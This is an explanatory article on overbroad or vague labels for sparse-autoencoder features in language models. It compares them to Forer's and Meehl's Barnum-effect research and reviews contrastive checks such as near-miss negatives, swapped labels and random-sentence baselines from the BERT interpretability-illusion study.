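# Overbroad feature labels that fit any group of texts, and contrastive checks against them

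## What a feature label claims, and how a vague one passes

A feature label is a short phrase that describes what one internal quantity of a language model responds to, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". These quantities are only numbers, and a method now in common use yields millions of them for a single model, so researchers need labels to understand what the model is doing. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) mentions three ways researchers then use these labels: tracing how features work together, steering a model by changing a feature's value, and auditing a model. It observes that researchers treat the label as if it picked out one definite thing.

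A label such as "formal writing" or "abstract concepts" can fit every text the labeller looked at and still reveal very little about the feature, because it would have fit a different set of texts about as well. Personality sketches that suit nearly everyone have the same fault, and psychologists call them Barnum descriptions.

### Features, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers to predict the next token. A feature, in the broad sense, is any single quantity inside the model that takes a value, called its activation, at each token. The feature is active when its activation is above zero. A text is activating if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens, and non-activating otherwise.

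A model's neurons, the individual units of its layers, are poor candidates for labelling because a single neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Almost the only label that covers all four is "text". Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) therefore looks for features in weighted sums of many neurons' activations, which can be pictured as directions in the space of the model's internal states.

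The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal state as a few active features out of many thousands. Call the state at one token x, a long list of numbers. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ, and any negative result becomes zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the state by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activation:

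x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Training minimizes both the squared error between x and x̂ and a penalty on total activation. The penalty keeps most features at zero on most tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs this way on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 were active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest activations at each token.

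Nobody decides in advance what any of these features will stand for. This is the method's appeal, but it also makes labels hard to check. *DECODE* (2026) notes that an SAE feature comes with no correct description to compare a proposed one against. Every score for a label is therefore a proxy for that comparison.

### How a label comes about

The usual procedure goes back to OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give a clear version of it for SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they select 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens and mark the tokens on which it fired. An explainer, which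 can be a model or a person, reads these snippets and writes the label. A scorer, also a model or a person, then uses the label to predict which other texts activate the feature.

Laboratories differ in which activating texts they show. The simplest choice is the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with examples from its top 20. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mixes up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the activation range, so the explainer also sees texts that activate the feature weakly.

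Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer for a concise description of what the examples have in common and add that it need not mention uninformative examples. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) asks for "one concise, general pattern shared by the activating contexts". A very broad label fully satisfies such instructions, and the broader it is, the smaller the risk that one of the texts falls outside it.

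Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list overly broad and generic summaries among the known weaknesses of model-written labels. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a stricter language for labels because ordinary English ones can be vague and inconsistent. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives its judging model a list of suspicious wordings: "things", "terms", "descriptions", "important words". Its rubric assigns a 3 to a label that is moderately broad but useful and a 1 to one too broad to be useful.

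The procedures above show the explainer only activating texts, which is customary but not necessary. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer also receives a group of documents on which the feature is inactive, and must answer in at most 20 words.

### Two claims in one phrase

Someone who labels a feature "quotation from a court judgment" claims that the feature is active where the phrase fits and inactive where it does not. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put this as the claim that a neuron is active on "all and only" the inputs that the explanation picks out. Gao and colleagues ask for explanations that are both necessary and sufficient for activation. Paulo and colleagues hold that a label should work as a binary classifier, meaning that someone given the label and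 a new text should be able to tell whether the feature is active on that text.

Reading activating texts tests only part of this. If a reader goes through ten of them and the phrase fits all ten, that is fair evidence that the feature is inactive where the phrase does not fit. But the reader has learned nothing about whether the feature is active wherever the phrase does fit. A counterexample would be a text that fits the phrase but leaves the feature at zero, and the reader could not have found one because the researcher collected only activating texts.

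The vague label "text that conveys information" fits practically everything, which leaves no texts that could disprove the claim that the feature is inactive elsewhere. The claim that the feature is active on all text that conveys information is absurd, but the label passes because nobody has checked this.

### Recall, precision and two further measures

Some standard measures quantify the two halves by treating the label as a prediction of the feature's activity.

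Recall is the share of activating texts that the label fits. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-activating texts that the label fits. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating texts that a scorer using the label accepts and the share of non-activating texts that the scorer rejects:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

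A label that fits every text has a recall of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1, so it scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, holds that a good label needs both high recall and high precision. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use a toy case to show what goes wrong when a label has only one. Their example has a neuron that is active on pets and six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct label "pet", so only its precision of 0.5 shows that it is too broad. The label "dog" is too narrow, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. They also point out that a very common check, showing people highly activating inputs and asking whether the description fits, measures only recall.

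The papers use different terms for these measures. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which is recall as defined above. They use "sensitivity" to mean that the feature responds reliably to text that matches the label, which is precision. They treat the feature as a detector of the concept, while the definitions above treat the label as a predictor of the feature, and swapping those roles swaps the two measures. Feldhus and Kopf call recall "coverage" and precision "purity".

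### Vague, overbroad, shared

An overbroad label fits the texts that activate the feature but also many that do not. "Animal" is overbroad for the pet neuron, though it still excludes pictures of bridges. A vague label is the extreme case, fitting most texts of any kind. Paulo and colleagues print a real example from a random selection, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". Almost every newspaper sentence contains such a noun. Where vagueness begins depends on the collection. For example, "formal writing" excludes much of the web but almost nothing in an archive of contracts.

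A shared label fits several different features equally well, but it isn't necessarily vague. For example, one feature might be active on the quotation mark that opens an excerpt from a judgment, and another on the case name after the excerpt. The label "quotation from a court judgment" fits both, so it doesn't distinguish them. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* points out that saying a model uses "the" feature with a certain label therefore means only that it uses one of the features with that label.

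### An invented example

The feature and all the counts in this example are made up. The feature is active on quotations from court judgments. One person labels it "formal writing" and another labels it "quotation from a court judgment". A scorer checks each label against three groups of ten texts. The first group activates the feature. The second contains random negatives (non-activating texts drawn at random from the corpus): a recipe, a match report, forum posts, and a few business pages. The third contains near misses (non-activating texts chosen because they closely resemble the activating ones): statutes, contracts, and prose from law journals.

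| | "Formal writing" | "Quotation from a court judgment" |
|---|---|---|
| Fits activating texts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fits random texts | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fits near misses | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Balanced accuracy against random texts | (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80 | (0.9 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy against near misses | (1.0 + 0.0) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.90 |

On the activating texts alone, "formal writing" fits all ten and the better label fits nine. When random texts are added, "formal writing" scores 0.80 and the better label 0.95, but a researcher who has only the first label may well accept 0.80. The score is that high because six of the random texts are casual, such as recipes, and the label correctly excludes them by tone without mentioning courts. The near misses are as formal as the activating texts but don't quote a judgment. "Formal writing" can't distinguish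 the two groups, so its score drops to chance. The better label's score falls by 0.05, the effect of a single misjudged text when each group has ten.

An even vaguer label, such as "text that conveys information", would fit all thirty texts and score 0.50 against either group. Comparison with random texts is enough to detect that, but it misses labels that are far too broad yet don't fit every text.

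Current work uses both kinds of comparison. The scorer in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) sees ten texts at a time, five that activate the feature and five drawn at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses random inactive texts, and adds a harder set on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature fires.

Testing on equal numbers of activating and random texts also overstates a broad label's precision, because activating texts are rare in the corpus. According to Paulo and colleagues, most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. If one text in a thousand activates the invented feature, "formal writing" fits that text and about 400 of the other 999, so its precision is about 0.25%, compared with 71% (10 in 14) in the even mix.

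Balanced accuracy can miss this kind of error entirely. Oikarinen and colleagues class it among the measures that favour overly generic labels, especially for rarely active features. Suppose a feature is active on one text in a thousand, and its label fits all the activating texts and an equal number of others. Half the texts the label fits don't activate the feature, so its precision is 0.5. But they make up only one in 999 of the non-activating texts, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.001 and the balanced accuracy is about 0.9995.

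Testing a label on near misses, the texts most like the feature's own, shows whether the label separates the two groups. An overbroad label makes its errors on these near misses. Scoring a swapped label, one written for another feature, on this feature's texts shows how much of the score depends on having the right label.

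## Forer's personality sketch and the test of swapped profiles

Psychologists met this problem in descriptions of people long before anyone labelled features. A psychologist who has described a client's personality from a test can ask the client whether the description is right, and may count a yes as evidence for the test. Bertram Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, called this "personal validation" and argued that the yes is useless when the description would also suit most other people. He had already argued this with a night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting and cited his clients' agreement as proof. Forer told him that a psychologist could do the readings blindfolded and get the same agreement.

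### One sketch for 39 students

Forer demonstrated this in his introductory psychology class. He had told the students about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, job duties and secret hopes, and they asked to take it. Thirty-nine filled it in, and Forer promised each a short personality sketch. A week later, each student received a typed sketch with his or her name on it. The sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the sentences from a newsstand astrology book. To keep students from reading each other's copies, he seated them two places apart, using a quiz that day as an excuse.

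The sketch had 13 statements. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Another covered both possibilities by describing the reader as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Others mentioned unused abilities, worry beneath a disciplined surface, and doubts about past decisions.

The students rated the sketch from 0 to 5 for how well it revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2. Forer reports only this distribution, which gives a mean of 4.26. The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average they accepted 10.2 of the 13. After collecting the papers, Forer read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar on their sheet. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

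Only two students marked all 13 statements true, so at least 14 of the 16 who gave the sketch a perfect score had rejected or doubted some part of it. The students also rated the questionnaire, and all but one gave it a 4 or a 5. These ratings had no significant relation to how many statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Once enough of the sketch had seemed right, the students approved of the method behind it, with little regard for the statements that had seemed wrong.

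Forer attributed the result to what he called universal validity. A universally valid statement applies equally well to most or all of a population, so it cannot be used to tell individuals apart, just as having two eyes does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. Some of his statements came closer to this than others. Thirty-eight of the 39 students agreed that they tended to be self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

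### Meehl's name for the effect

Paul Meehl (1956) named the effect in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, a paper mainly about how clinicians should turn test scores into descriptions of patients. Many clinical reports reminded Meehl of what his colleague Donald Paterson called "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum". Barnum was a showman whose formula for success was to have a little something for everybody. Meehl proposed "Barnum effect" as a term of reproach for procedures whose descriptions fit the patient largely because they are trivial. He added that such reports can hide specific and possibly wrong claims among statements that fit almost anyone.

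His argument rests on base rates, meaning how common a trait is in the group under examination. Suppose a test detects 80% of patients with brain damage and wrongly flags 15% of the others. If one patient in ten has brain damage, then among 100 patients the test correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 13 or 14. A positive result is more likely to be wrong than right. Meehl gives the general condition for the opposite case:

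P / (1 − P) > false-positive rate / detection rate

Here P is the share of patients who have the trait. In the example, the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 0.19, so the condition fails.

Barnum statements are the opposite case, because nearly everyone has the trait they describe. If 90 patients in 100 have it, a clinician who ascribes it to all of them without any test is right 90 times. A test with the same error rates as before would be right about 80 times. The clinician is right more often, but without having learned anything about any individual patient. Meehl's own example is a report that a psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others.

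### Accepting a description and recognizing one's own

Forer's students each received only one description and were not asked to compare it with another. Their agreement shows that they accepted the description, but not that they could tell it from a description of somebody else. A psychologist needs to demonstrate that people can do this if the test is supposed to measure individuals. Forer held that validation requires a variety of confirmed predictions that differentiate among clients.

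Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, review several attempts to separate the two judgments. In a 1977 experiment, Greene asked students whether a general sketch was accurate and whether it described them as unique persons. They said that it was accurate but did not describe them as unique persons, and they realized that it would suit their classmates as well. Harris and Greene later gave students a Barnum sketch, genuine feedback from a personality inventory, and feedback from the same inventory with the scores inverted. The students rated the Barnum sketch the most accurate and the least individual of the three.

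In experiments by several other groups, however, participants rated a general sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people can separate accuracy from uniqueness when a researcher asks about each directly, but may not do so unprompted. They also reject the view that participants are simply gullible. People accept many Barnum statements because the statements do fit them and because they have nothing to compare the statements with. Almost everyone would reject a sketch that was obviously wrong about them, such as one that said they had one brown eye and one grey.

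Whether people accept a profile also depends partly on its content. *Maling av personlighet* (2005), a Norwegian article on measuring personality, describes a study by Andersen and Nordvik in which people saw an arbitrary profile and then took the personality test. The closer a score in the profile was to their real one, the more they agreed with it. So a high rating can be some evidence that a profile fits, at least when the profile makes definite claims, though Forer's sketch made few of them.

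### Choosing one's own profile from a set

In a direct test of discrimination, a person tries to pick out their own description from a set that includes other people's. Shawn Carlson ran this test with two kinds of description in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (1983). *Nature* published the work as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985).

Astrologers wrote the first kind of profile, a personality description based on each volunteer's time and place of birth. The second kind came from the California Psychological Inventory, a questionnaire of 480 true-or-false items that yields scores on 18 scales such as dominance and sociability. Each volunteer received three astrological descriptions, their own and two written for other volunteers, and picked the one that fit best. Volunteers did the same with the inventory profiles. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

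Carlson also formed a control group. Each control received the same three descriptions as a matched volunteer, but none was the control's own. The controls matter because some descriptions appeal to nearly everybody. A volunteer may choose their own profile because it is flattering, without recognizing themselves in it, and the controls will then tend to choose it too.

| Type of description | Volunteers who chose their own | Controls who chose that same description | Chance |
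|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory profile | 25 of 56 (45%) | 21 of 50 (42%) | 33% |
| Astrologer's text | 28 of 83 (34%) | 42 of 94 (45%) | 33% |

The controls chose the volunteers' inventory profiles almost as often as the volunteers did, and they could not have been recognizing themselves. The volunteers' 45%, though above chance, is therefore weak evidence of self-recognition. On the astrologers' texts, the volunteers did no better than chance, and the controls chose the volunteer's text more often than the volunteers did. Carlson attributed the controls' result to statistical fluctuation because it fell short of the threshold he had fixed in advance.

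Carlson drew no conclusion about astrology from this part of the study. The volunteers had also failed to identify their own profiles from an established personality inventory, so their failure with the astrologers' texts could not be evidence against the astrologers. He based his case against astrology on a separate task, in which astrologers tried to match birth charts to inventory profiles. Carlson lists four possible reasons for the volunteers' failure with the inventory. They may have had trouble reading the profiles, which were graphs, or they may have avoided an accurate but unwelcome profile. The inventory may also measure traits that people do not easily recognize in themselves, or people may be unable to recognize accurate descriptions of themselves.

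Critics blamed the design. In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, published in a journal devoted to anomalous claims, Suitbert Ertel (2009) collects their objections and adds his own. Carlson drew the two other profiles at random, so some sets contained three profiles too similar to tell apart easily. One astrologer who was given such sets to match noticed the similarity and withdrew from the study. Ertel would also have preferred a choice between two profiles, which is easier, and many more participants. The psychologist Hans Eysenck objected to the inventory itself and called its scales arbitrary.

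The complaint about sample size is fair. With groups of 56 and 50, the 95% margin of error on the difference between volunteers and controls is about 19 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate ability to recognize oneself. Ertel's reanalysis did not find one. He counted a volunteer's own profile as found if it came first or second, and got 73% for the volunteers and 68% for the controls, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.28). Separately, he argued that the astrologers in the matching task had done slightly better than chance.

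*Science versus the stars* (2008) used the simpler format that Ertel asked for. Fifty-two college students each received two summaries based on a short personality inventory, the NEO-FFI, and two based on computer-generated birth charts. In each pair, one summary was the student's own. The other belonged to another volunteer picked at random, according to Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?*, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. About 80% of the students identified their own inventory summary, but they did no better than guessing with the astrological ones. Their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of summary.

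That result separates the two judgments more cleanly than Carlson's could. The same students tended to accept both kinds of summary, and only the choice between their own and a stranger's showed that one kind held information about them. It is hard to say why they succeeded where Carlson's volunteers had failed, because the studies used different inventories, presented the results differently and offered different numbers of options.

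### What carries over to labels for texts

All of this evidence concerns descriptions of people, so applying it to labels for groups of texts is an analogy, but some of the causes carry over well. The label "text that conveys information" fits a large share of texts, just as a statement about self-criticism fits a large share of students. Vague labels can also be stretched, so a reader can make "abstract concepts" cover a sermon or a tax form. Labels that join several alternatives with "or" resemble Forer's statement about being both sociable and reserved. And an explainer that sees only activating texts checks only whether a label fits those texts, as Forer's students checked only whether the sketch fit them.

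Each of Forer's students judged the sketch against one person, while a labeller has many texts, which helps against some broad labels. A label that fits 95% of all texts, about the rate at which Forer's students accepted his safest statements, has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of fitting all of ten random texts. The invented label "formal writing", which fit four random texts in ten, has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. If it fits ten activating texts, its base rate is a poor explanation, and the texts are probably more formal than the corpus. The Barnum effect is therefore a good model for vague labels and a weaker one for labels that are merely overbroad.

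This calculation assumes that somebody fixed the label before seeing the texts. Forer fixed his sketch in advance, but a labeller reads the texts first and can loosen the label until it covers all of them. In this respect, labelling is more prone to overbroad descriptions than Forer's classroom experiment was.

Dickson and Kelly report that people accept favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones, and find a sketch more convincing when the researcher says it was written "for you". Neither influence has an obvious equivalent when someone reads forum posts and recipes. A person judging a personality sketch can also search a lifetime of memories for an occasion that fits a statement, while a 32-token snippet gives an annotator much less material. Annotators may well want their own labels to be right, but this differs from wanting to be well liked, and these experiments did not examine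 it.

The swapped-label control is the nearest equivalent of the matching experiments for model features, and it shares the difficulty Carlson had. If a scorer cannot tell a feature's own label from another feature's, the label may be bad, the two features may be nearly alike, or the scorer may be unable to do the task. Carlson could see that his volunteers' failure was ambiguous only because he had also given them profiles from an established inventory. A similar check for labels would be to give the same scorer some features whose correct labels are already known.

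## Patterns that annotators found in random sets of sentences

Because labellers read the texts before choosing a label, they may find one that fits even when the texts have nothing special in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens by including sets of random sentences among the sets that annotators read for patterns.

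### The experiment

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, they took a list of 768 numbers from BERT's last layer and treated each position in the list as a neuron. The sentences came from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset called QNLI, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

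Annotators saw ten sentences at a time, all from one corpus. Some sets held the ten with the highest values for a randomly picked neuron. Others held the ten with the highest values for a random direction, which is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers with random weights. The remaining sets held ten sentences drawn at random.

Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus it came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property of topic, wording or form shared by at least three of the ten sentences. Annotators could also answer that there was no pattern.

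| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Mean sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

The annotators found far more patterns in the top-activating sets than in the random sets, and those patterns covered about seven sentences on average instead of five. Coverage varies between patterns, with a standard deviation of about two sentences in each row, so a pattern that covers five or six sentences could easily come from either kind of set.

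The 14% understates the risk in ordinary labelling because it counts only the random sets in which both annotators found a pattern. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (52%). Annotators said yes in 19 of their 58 individual verdicts on these sets, so one person working alone would have labelled about a third of them. Requiring both annotators to find a pattern lowers this rate to 14%, but lowers the rate for neuron sets only from 84% to 80%.

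### Why random sentences so often share something

Ten random sentences can easily include three that share a property by chance. If one sentence in ten in some corpus mentions a date, the chance that at least three of ten random sentences do so is about 7%. But an annotator will accept any shared property, not just dates. If there are 20 unrelated properties that are each as common as dates, the chance that at least one of them appears in three or more of the ten sentences is about 77%.

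In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues asked graduate students to find patterns in the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. They counted any pattern that occurred in at least three fragments, arguing that this would be unlikely to happen with random sentences, but they describe no test of that claim on random sets. Each neuron was judged by one student. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

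By the same arithmetic as before, if one fragment in ten has a property, at least three fragments in a random set of 25 will have it 46% of the time. If one in twenty has it, this will happen 13% of the time. Some of the students' patterns are very unlikely to be due to chance, such as one neuron's fragments all ending in the word "substitutes". A topic such as television shows could more easily appear by chance if it covers only three fragments, because an encyclopedia has many articles about television.

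Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns in their random sets to topics that run through each corpus, and the results do differ between corpora. At least one annotator found a pattern in six of the nine random sets from QNLI, six of the nine from Wikipedia and three of the six from novels, but in none of the five from Quora. If three of ten random Wikipedia sentences are about population figures, an annotator who writes "census data" has described those three correctly, but the label isn't evidence that the sentences were selected for a shared feature. Similarly, Forer's students were correct to agree that they were self-critical, but their agreement wasn't evidence that the description was specific to them.

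### Which labels would fit a fresh sample

The paper's appendix lists the annotators' labels by corpus but doesn't mark which ones came from random sets. Several of the labels would fit many new random sentences from the same corpus. "Direct statements of fact", from the Wikipedia list, would fit most sentences in an encyclopedia, and "numbers and dates" and "named locations" would fit a great many. The list for novels includes "short statements about a character performing an action", which would fit many of the sentences in most novels.

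Other labels are much narrower, such as "printing presses", "Windows 8" and "minerals". It would be surprising if three of ten random sentences were about printing presses, so that label is good evidence of selection even if it covers only three. "Direct statements of fact" would be weak evidence even if it covered all ten. Interpreting the number of sentences a label covers therefore requires knowing how common the label is in the corpus.

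"Very long sentences" is harder to judge. If "very long" means long for that corpus, the label excludes most sentences, and ten matches would be informative. But the phrase sets no minimum length, so an annotator can lower the standard until a third sentence qualifies. Counting words would settle whether the sentences are unusually long. The paper's example of a structural pattern, sentences that are all the same length, describes a relation among the ten sentences, so a scorer cannot apply it to a single new text.

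A label's base rate also depends on the corpus. "Questions" appears in the list for novels, where it excludes most sentences, but it would fit nearly every sentence on Quora. The annotators knew when they were reading Quora and could ignore that every sentence was a question. This may be part of why they found no patterns in the random Quora sets, though five sets are too few to tell. An explainer that sees only activating texts, with no description of the corpus, has no way to discount a pattern common to the whole corpus.

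### Disagreement as a warning sign

The annotators split on 38% of the random sets but 8% of the neuron sets. In an even mix, a set on which they split would be almost five times as likely to be random as to be a neuron set. That ratio is rough because it depends on just two neuron sets, but using a second annotator seems worthwhile.

Two annotators can also disagree rarely just because both say yes to almost everything. If their verdicts had been unrelated but their overall rates of saying yes had stayed the same, they would have disagreed on about 13 of the 29 random sets, five or six of the 33 direction sets and seven of the 25 neuron sets. They actually disagreed on 11, six and two. They agreed clearly more often than chance would explain only on the neuron sets. Both found a pattern in four random sets, which is close to the three expected by chance.

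This calculation treats the annotators as interchangeable, but they reported patterns at different rates. Of the six people in the paper's tally, one recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets (a set can contain several). Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination". The tally is imperfect evidence for this because it does not separate random sets from the others, so the second annotator may have received sets with more patterns in them. It also adds up to 204 annotations, while two for each of the 87 sets would be 174, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

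The results record only whether both annotators found a pattern, so a set counted as an agreement even if one person wrote "numbers and dates" and the other wrote "war history". *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how much descriptions differed in meaning when four people and two AI models each described sets of images generated for 100 SAE features.

That measure would detect the mismatch between dates and wars, but not a vague label that every annotator wrote. There is good reason to distrust a label when annotators disagree, but agreement mainly rules out a pattern that only one annotator imagined.

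### Neuron 221 and the change of corpus

Most of the patterns in the neuron sets were probably real similarities between the sentences, but Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that they could still misdescribe the neuron. On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A researcher with only that corpus might well label the neuron "questions about the meaning of songs".

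In QNLI, the top sentences for the same neuron begin with a date and report an event, such as talks about a new football stadium or an air battle in 1940. In the novels, characters take things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set suggests a clear label, but the three labels are almost unrelated. One of the QNLI sentences is about the rock band Queen, and someone who already believed the first label might see it as partial confirmation.

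Changing the corpus provides a contrast because it removes features common to the texts in the first corpus. Nearly every Quora text is a question, so a labeller who has read only Quora texts cannot tell whether the neuron activates only on questions, but the sentences from novels show that it doesn't. Across the four corpora, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after grouping labels that meant the same thing.

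This test mostly measures recall, since it checks whether the label also fits activating texts from other corpora. It detects labels that are too narrow, such as the one about songs, and labels that are vague within one corpus, such as "questions" on Quora. But a label that is vague everywhere, such as "text that conveys information", would pass in all four corpora.

A set of sentences can have a real pattern that reveals little about the neuron. Annotators found patterns as often for directions with randomly chosen weights as for neurons. BERT gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction may come from one neighbourhood of similar sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this local semantic coherence.

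To test this explanation, they compared the similarity among a set's top sentences with the similarity between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The two overlapped more for sets with patterns (0.026, where 1 is complete overlap) than for sets without (0.010). The difference is statistically significant and supports the explanation, but both overlaps are small.

Random sets and random directions control for different errors. Random sets show how often people find a pattern in texts chosen at random. Random directions show how often the model's geometry groups similar texts together along a direction that nobody has reason to think represents a concept. Randomly initialized networks extend the second control to models that have learned nothing.

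Some of the neurons in the paper do track something that holds across corpora. The researchers checked this without annotators by sorting each corpus into five groups by a neuron's value and counting common words in each group. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose. Only 1.9% did so in all four corpora, but chance would produce about 1.7% in one corpus and practically none in four.

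### How far the numbers carry

The samples are small. With 29 random sets, the 95% interval around the 14% runs from about 5% to 31%, and the one around the 52% from 34% to 69%. The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron is based on even less data, because the 25 neuron sets are spread over four corpora and at most 12 neurons can have appeared in more than one. The paper gives no comparable count for random sets, which might also produce several distinct patterns across four corpora.

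The sets also overlap. On Quora, the 1% of sentences that lie furthest from the rest fill 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 neurons. Annotators repeatedly saw the same nested quotation marks, so the perfect score for random directions on Quora partly reflects one pattern counted several times. The researchers report that the illusion persisted when they removed these outliers.

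They also say they did the annotation themselves. They knew that some sets were random but not which ones, and this may have made them more careful than someone who expects every set to have a pattern. Researchers still often label their own features, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025). BERT is also an old model, and these neurons give one value per sentence, whereas SAE features give one per token. The 14% rate therefore can't be applied to current labels.

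No one seems to have repeated the random-set control directly, although it is easy to run. The closest later baseline is in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). For each vector, graduate students read the 30 words or word pieces it promotes most strongly and looked for concepts shared by at least four of them. In GPT-2, they tied 37% of these entries to a concept for real vectors and 16% for random ones. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The random items were vectors, not groups of words, so this baseline is closer to the random directions than to the random sets.

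Geva, Caciularu and colleagues also warn that annotators miss patterns, especially ones that require specialist knowledge. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) often labelled a feature by topic and overlooked its grammar. They rated random neurons 32.6 out of 100 for interpretability and random SAE features 52.8. Comparing the two ratings is useful, but without a rating for unrelated texts it is hard to say how much of the 32.6 reflects real patterns.

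In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged features without knowing which of two kinds of sparse autoencoder had produced them. This keeps the comparison between the two kinds fair, but it does not show how often the raters would have found an explanation for texts that had nothing in common.

A random-set baseline makes sense only if labellers can decline to answer, since otherwise they will label every random set. Some recent studies allow this. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) gives its annotators the option "None", and *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tells its labelling model to answer "Unlabelable" when the sentences have no common thread. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image features, instead discards responses from participants whose explanations for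 both neurons were missing or very vague. This removes poor responses, but the remaining data don't show how often people give no explanation or a very vague one.

Models sometimes describe a pattern when they should answer that there is no clear one. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o lists of 30 words or word pieces, each paired with the five words or word pieces that one component of a language model most strongly associates with it. GPT-4o could describe a pattern or answer "Unclear". Five graduate students checked its answers for 272 components and found that in 80% of cases it was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of its failures, it had described a pattern that the students could not see.

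The students counted a pattern only if it held for at least 20 of the 30 items, a much stricter rule than three out of ten. Even a property found in half of all items would meet this threshold in only about 5% of random draws. The strict threshold removes most coincidences, but a label that fits nearly everything will still pass almost every time.

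## Finding the odd text out, with no label at all

In an intruder task, the rater sees several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, in random order, and picks the one that doesn't belong. The rater doesn't have to name a pattern. People asked to name one may invent it, and an invented pattern doesn't help them find the intruder.

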